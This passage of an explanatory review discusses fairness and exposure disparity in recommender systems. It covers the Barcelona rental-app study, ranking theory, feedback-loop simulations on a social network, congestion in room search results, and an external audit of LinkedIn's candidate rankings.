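The researchers plotted the balanced nDCG of all six systems against two measures of disparity. Among the ranking models, the more accurate ones mostly had smaller gaps between groups of listers. They also had slightly larger disparities between groups of seekers, as measured by D_model. CF was an exception to this second pattern because it was both inaccurate and uneven across groups of seekers. Random selection treated groups of listers evenly but gave them weak lists, and it treated groups of seekers unevenly.

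The paper's abstract says that introducing the algorithms strengthened inequalities between groups, while the paper's fifth observation is that improving accuracy made the system fairer to listers. For listers, the two statements are compatible because moving from random selection to ranking widened the gaps, while moving to a more accurate ranking model narrowed them. For seekers, whether the abstract's claim holds depends on the measure. Ranking concentrated exposure on fewer individuals, but the baseline also scored badly on D_model.

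The baseline may score badly partly because its low CTRs inflate D_model. Listers requested XGB-2's seekers 1.84 times as often as the baseline's, so if proportional inequality were identical under both models, the baseline's D_model would be about 84% higher than XGB-2's. The same effect lowers XGB-2's D_model, so the real disparity under the more accurate models could be larger than the plot shows.

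Solans and colleagues write in their results that accuracy seems to affect the disparity among seekers only weakly, but in their discussion they write that slightly larger inequities accompanied higher accuracy, "validating the hypothesis" of Singh and Joachims. The first description is better. CF and the baseline do not follow the trend, which leaves only four points, and four unrelated points slope upwards half the time. Very small groups also affect where the points lie. For example, if every group under CF had a CTR of 0.25 and its three "gay friendly" seekers received half of their proportional exposure, those three people would add 0.25 to CF's D_model, on a chart that runs from 0 to 1.6.

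The hypothesis also differs from what the plot tests. Singh and Joachims argued that systems built to maximise usefulness to the person searching are "oblivious" to the effect on the people or things they rank. Such a system may treat them unequally, but it does not follow that a more accurate system will treat them more unequally.

### What it would take to find one

A trade-off exists if a company must give up some accuracy to gain fairness. Finding one requires building systems that pursue both aims and varying the weight on each, as Singh and Joachims did in their own method. Solans and colleagues do not report that any of the company's five models was trained for fairness, so another system might have been both fairer and more accurate than all five.

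Recent theory makes this more likely. In *Scoring Is Not Enough*, Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026) examined systems that score each item and sort by score, as the rental app's models apparently did. They proved that such systems cannot always reach the best combinations of usefulness and fairness, even with unlimited data and some randomness in the scores. Fairness depends on who else is on the list, whereas usefulness is the sum of what each item contributes.

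Suppose a list contains one man and two women, all equally suitable. With the rental study's weights, putting the man first gives him an exposure of 1 and the women an average of 0.57. Putting him last gives him 0.50 and the women 0.82. The fairest order puts him in the middle, which gives him 0.63 and the women 0.75. A fixed score based on suitability and gender cannot produce this order, because the two women get the same score and are ranked next to each other.

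Singh and colleagues tested an alternative that first estimates relevance and then builds the list one position at a time, keeping several partial lists as it goes. On small artificial lists, where they could check every possible order, this came close to the best possible results, while scoring fell well short. The difference was much smaller when usefulness had most of the weight, and a company that cares only about usefulness loses nothing by sorting on relevance. The finding therefore concerns what the rental company could have achieved if it had also aimed at fairness.

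Greater equity could still have made the matching less effective. Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026), in *Equity by Design?*, simulated markets using film ratings, product reviews and artificial data, and guaranteed every producer a minimum level of exposure. When each consumer saw one item, consumers lost almost nothing, because the system could show each producer to people who liked what it offered. With ten items per consumer, the strictest guarantee reduced the average relevance of what consumers saw by 15–25%. The loss should be larger where consumers share the same favourites, which may be true of the rental app's listers, who see about 20 profiles and consistently favour millennials.

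Going by the rental study's figures, abandoning ranking altogether on the app would lower listers' average nDCG from 0.49 back to 0.42, a loss of roughly 14%. Mixing some random suggestions into ranked lists should lower it less. Sharing out exposure might even produce more matches. In a further simulation with limited stock, Seputis and colleagues found that moderate guarantees often increased the share of goods sold by steering buyers away from products about to run out, and a seeker with 73 requests is in much the same position as those products.

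## How was the study received, and what has later work added?

The study has attracted little attention. Crossref, a registry where publishers report their papers' references, had counted five citations of it by July 2025. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey by Fabris and colleagues of the data used in fairness research, lists the study's records as "Barcelona Room Rental" and marks them as not available. Solans and colleagues had kept the records on their own research systems, where only project members could open them. This protected the app's users, but it also prevents outsiders from recalculating the results for the smallest groups or finding out when each model ran.

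Mbedzi and Paepae (2026), in *Real estate recommender systems*, reviewed 59 studies published between 2005 and 2025 and found that 80% relied on proprietary datasets. They also found little auditing for fairness, despite documented discrimination in housing. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, reviewed 176 audits of online platforms and found that researchers concentrated on a few platforms, on Western countries (especially the United States) and on material in English. A rental app in Barcelona is a less usual subject. However, because the app offered its users only two gender categories, the rental study treats gender as binary, a weakness that Urman and colleagues found in many audits.

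The study was part of a longer line of work by its authors. Solans completed a doctorate at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in 2022 with the thesis *Algorithmic Fairness in Practice*, and the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *David Solans* page lists Castillo and Calsamiglia as supervisors. That year Castillo gave a talk on the disparate effects of recommender systems, based on the doctoral work of Solans and Fabbri, according to *Algorithmic Fairness*, Castillo's online list of publications and talks. Castillo and Bonchi had earlier helped design FA*IR (2017), an algorithm that changes a ranking to give a disadvantaged group a minimum share of the places at every point down the list, whereas the rental study only measured rankings.

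### Exposure after many rounds

Three of the rental study's authors also worked on feedback loops, which the study had left out. In *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021) simulated what happens when a social network repeatedly suggests people to follow and then learns from the suggestions users accept. They presented the work in 2022 at ICWSM, a social media conference.

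The researchers started with a sample of 500,000 users from Tuenti, a social network once popular in Spain. The sample had 2.8 million links, each showing that one user had posted on another's wall. They split the users into two age groups, with the cutoff at 16, and the smaller group made up 30% of users. In each round of the simulation, the recommender trained on the current network and suggested three friends of friends to each of a randomly chosen fifth of the users, who accepted one suggestion each on average. The program added the accepted links to the network and never suggested the rejected ones again. Over 20 rounds, this adds about 2 million links and expands the network by roughly 70%.

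The researchers expected the results to depend on homophily, the tendency to connect with members of one's own group:

homophily = share of a group's links that stay inside the group − group's share of all users

The minority in the Tuenti sample had a homophily of 0.42, meaning 72% of its links went to its own members. The researchers made four more networks, with minorities of 10% to 45%, by relabelling users and redirecting links. In one of them, the minority connected mostly with the other group (a homophily of −0.25).

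They tested four recommenders. One used collaborative filtering. Another, SALSA, used random walks through the network and was the basis of Twitter's "who to follow" feature. Adamic-Adar scored pairs of users by their shared contacts, giving less weight to very popular ones. The last chose at random among friends of friends.

Homophilic minorities received more than their share of the recommendations, while the minority that mostly connected with the other group received less. Under collaborative filtering the disparity grew quickly and then levelled off, but under SALSA it was still growing after 20 rounds. The other two methods had much weaker effects. The results changed little whether the simulated users always took the first suggestion, picked one at random or favoured the higher-ranked ones. Fabbri and colleagues are inconsistent about the separate effects of homophily and group size.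 In their summary, homophily determines how fast the disparity grows and group size determines how large it becomes, but their description of the charts reverses these roles.

The inequality between individuals was greater. In the network with a 10% minority, the best-connected 1% of the minority received more than 75% of that group's exposure after only five rounds. In the network whose minority connected mostly with the majority, recommendations to follow majority members had narrowed to the best-connected 3% of the majority after 15 rounds. Even under Adamic-Adar, a fifth of users consistently received three-quarters of the exposure.

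These numbers do not transfer directly to the rental app. The simulation never removes a link, so popular users keep gaining followers, whereas a popular seeker finds a room and stops looking. A feedback loop could still preserve an advantage for a type of seeker, such as young people. The findings about groups are harder to apply because Solans and colleagues reported results for listers and seekers separately, so their figures do not show whether, for example, young listers mainly chose young seekers. The simulated users also had no preference for their own group when they accepted suggestions, a limitation that Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge.

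Even the random recommender gave homophilic minorities a slight advantage, because it drew only on friends of friends, and existing links determined who those were. *Random Isn't Always Fair* (2022) makes the general point that a system can give all the candidates for each list equal exposure and still produce unequal exposure overall, because different lists have different candidates.

The exposure figures for the rental study's random baseline can reflect where people were searching as well as chance. Suppose 20 seekers qualify for each room in one district and 200 in another, and the app shows every lister 20 of them at random. A seeker in the first district appears on every list there, while one in the second appears on a tenth of the lists there. If the districts have equal numbers of rooms, a group that mostly searches in the second will have a D_T below 1 under the random baseline,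 although nobody has discriminated against it. Comparing a model with the baseline still makes sense, since both drew on the same pools.

### When renters all see the same rooms

In their 2023 draft, Calsamiglia and colleagues study the other side of the market, where renters choose among rooms. The platform ranked rooms by criteria such as how recently the landlord had posted them. It broke ties at random but used the same random order for every renter, so people with similar searches saw the same rooms first.

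A small share of rooms got most of the attention. The 20% of rooms that appeared most often accounted for about 65% of appearances in search results, the most-clicked 20% drew almost 70% of clicks, and the most-requested 20% received every request.

The figure for requests is the weakest evidence of congestion, although it sounds the most striking. The researchers worked from a random tenth of the platform's users, and their final sample contained 45,462 rooms and 1,202 renters, who sent 8,542 requests. Even if every request had gone to a different room, 81% of the rooms would have received none. If the renters had sent their requests at random, they would have reached about 17% of the rooms, not far above the actual 14.7%. The clicks are more informative. There were about two per room, and if they had been spread at random, the most-clicked 20% of rooms would have received about 41% of them,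 well below the actual share.

Once a renter had clicked on a room, the chance of a request was about 10% whether the room was first or twentieth on the page. Position therefore affected which rooms renters looked at much more than whether they requested a room after looking. The rental study's data include no such step between appearing on a list and receiving a request, so listers may have considered and rejected a seeker with a low CTR, or scrolled past them.

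Calsamiglia and colleagues tested whether a different ranking would help by estimating renters' preferences from their clicks and requests, then reordering the same search results. They combined a random order, newly drawn for each search, with a personalised order that put each renter's predicted favourites first. A weight, α, set the balance between the two, from 0 for fully random to 1 for fully personalised.

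Raising α improved matches but also increased congestion, and the platform's existing algorithm did poorly on both. With an α below 0.1, the rooms that renters requested would have had the same average value as in the data, but congestion in the data was as high as an α of about 0.34 would produce for clicks and 0.25 for requests. The platform could therefore have reduced congestion without giving renters worse rooms, provided that they searched, clicked and sent requests as often under the new order as under the old one.

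When the researchers shuffled the rooms' identities between searches, so that different renters no longer favoured the same rooms, personalisation stopped increasing congestion. Their main model probably overstates how similar renters' tastes are, because it predicts choices using only recorded characteristics, such as price and location. Those characteristics explain very little about which rooms people requested after clicking (the pseudo-R², a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, is 0.015). When the researchers divided renters into three groups with separate preferences, a little personalisation brought larger gains before congestion rose much.

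### An audit without the company's help

*An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025) audited a system that ranks job candidates for recruiters. Like the rental app, it shows one side of a market a ranked list of people from the other side. But the researchers did the audit without LinkedIn's cooperation or knowledge.

They used Recruiter Lite, a $170-a-month version of the service, because LinkedIn sells the full product only to established companies, for many thousands of dollars a year. Recruiter Lite showed them at most 1,000 candidates per search and identified only those within three steps of the account holder's network. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they collected the rankings of about 26,000 candidates across 78 searches.

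The LinkedIn researchers also had to guess people's gender and race. Their gender labels, inferred from first names, agreed with human annotators in 95% of the 5,700 profiles they checked. For race, the agreement was only 72%, even after they had reduced the categories to white and other. Users of the rental app had declared their own gender, age and languages. The LinkedIn researchers tried to create artificial candidates for controlled tests, but LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks hindered them.

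One of their main measures was skew:

skew at k = ln(group's share of the first k places / group's share of all candidates for that search)

If women are 40% of the candidates and hold seven of the first 25 places, their share of those places is 28% and their skew is ln(0.28/0.40) = −0.36. A skew of zero means a group's share of the places equals its share of the candidates. Without the logarithm, skew resembles the rental study's D_T, but it gives the first k places equal weight and ignores the rest. It also compares a group with the candidates for one search, while D_T compares it with all the seekers. Skew therefore avoids the problem of unequal pools, but it cannot detect bias in how LinkedIn selects the candidates.

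In 2019, LinkedIn introduced an algorithm that keeps each gender's share of the places close to its share of the candidates all the way down the list. It reported that the average skew of the worse-off group in the first 100 places improved from −0.259 to −0.011, or from 77% of its proportional share to 99%. Behzad and colleagues checked this against 12 searches for which they had nearly complete lists. Women often had less than their share of the top places, and the worse-off group's average skew was significantly below −0.011 in the first 25, 50, 75 and 100 places. Some skew is unavoidable in very short lists, since a group cannot hold 40% of three places, but a gap remained at the very top after the researchers allowed for this.

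The gaps had mostly disappeared by about the hundredth place. Behzad and colleagues infer from this that LinkedIn probably still adjusts its rankings by demographic group. This is weak evidence, because any order must match the candidate pool's exact proportions by the end of the list. Six of the eight searches they chose for having the most complete data had fewer than 200 candidates.

The researchers repeated many searches over five days to see who stayed near the top. Among candidates ranked in the top 25 or 50 on the first day, women were about 7 percentage points more likely than men to have dropped out of that group later. The rental study's exposure measure, which ignores timing, would miss a difference like this. The cause is unclear, since some candidates who disappeared may have found jobs.

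Unlike the rental study, the LinkedIn audit has no random baseline and no record of whom recruiters contacted. LinkedIn's scores combine estimates of how well a candidate fits the search and how likely they are to respond. Behzad and colleagues could not observe either estimate, so they cannot tell how much of the gap at the top comes from differences between the candidates and how much from errors in the scores. But they named the company and published their code, so other researchers can repeat the searches.
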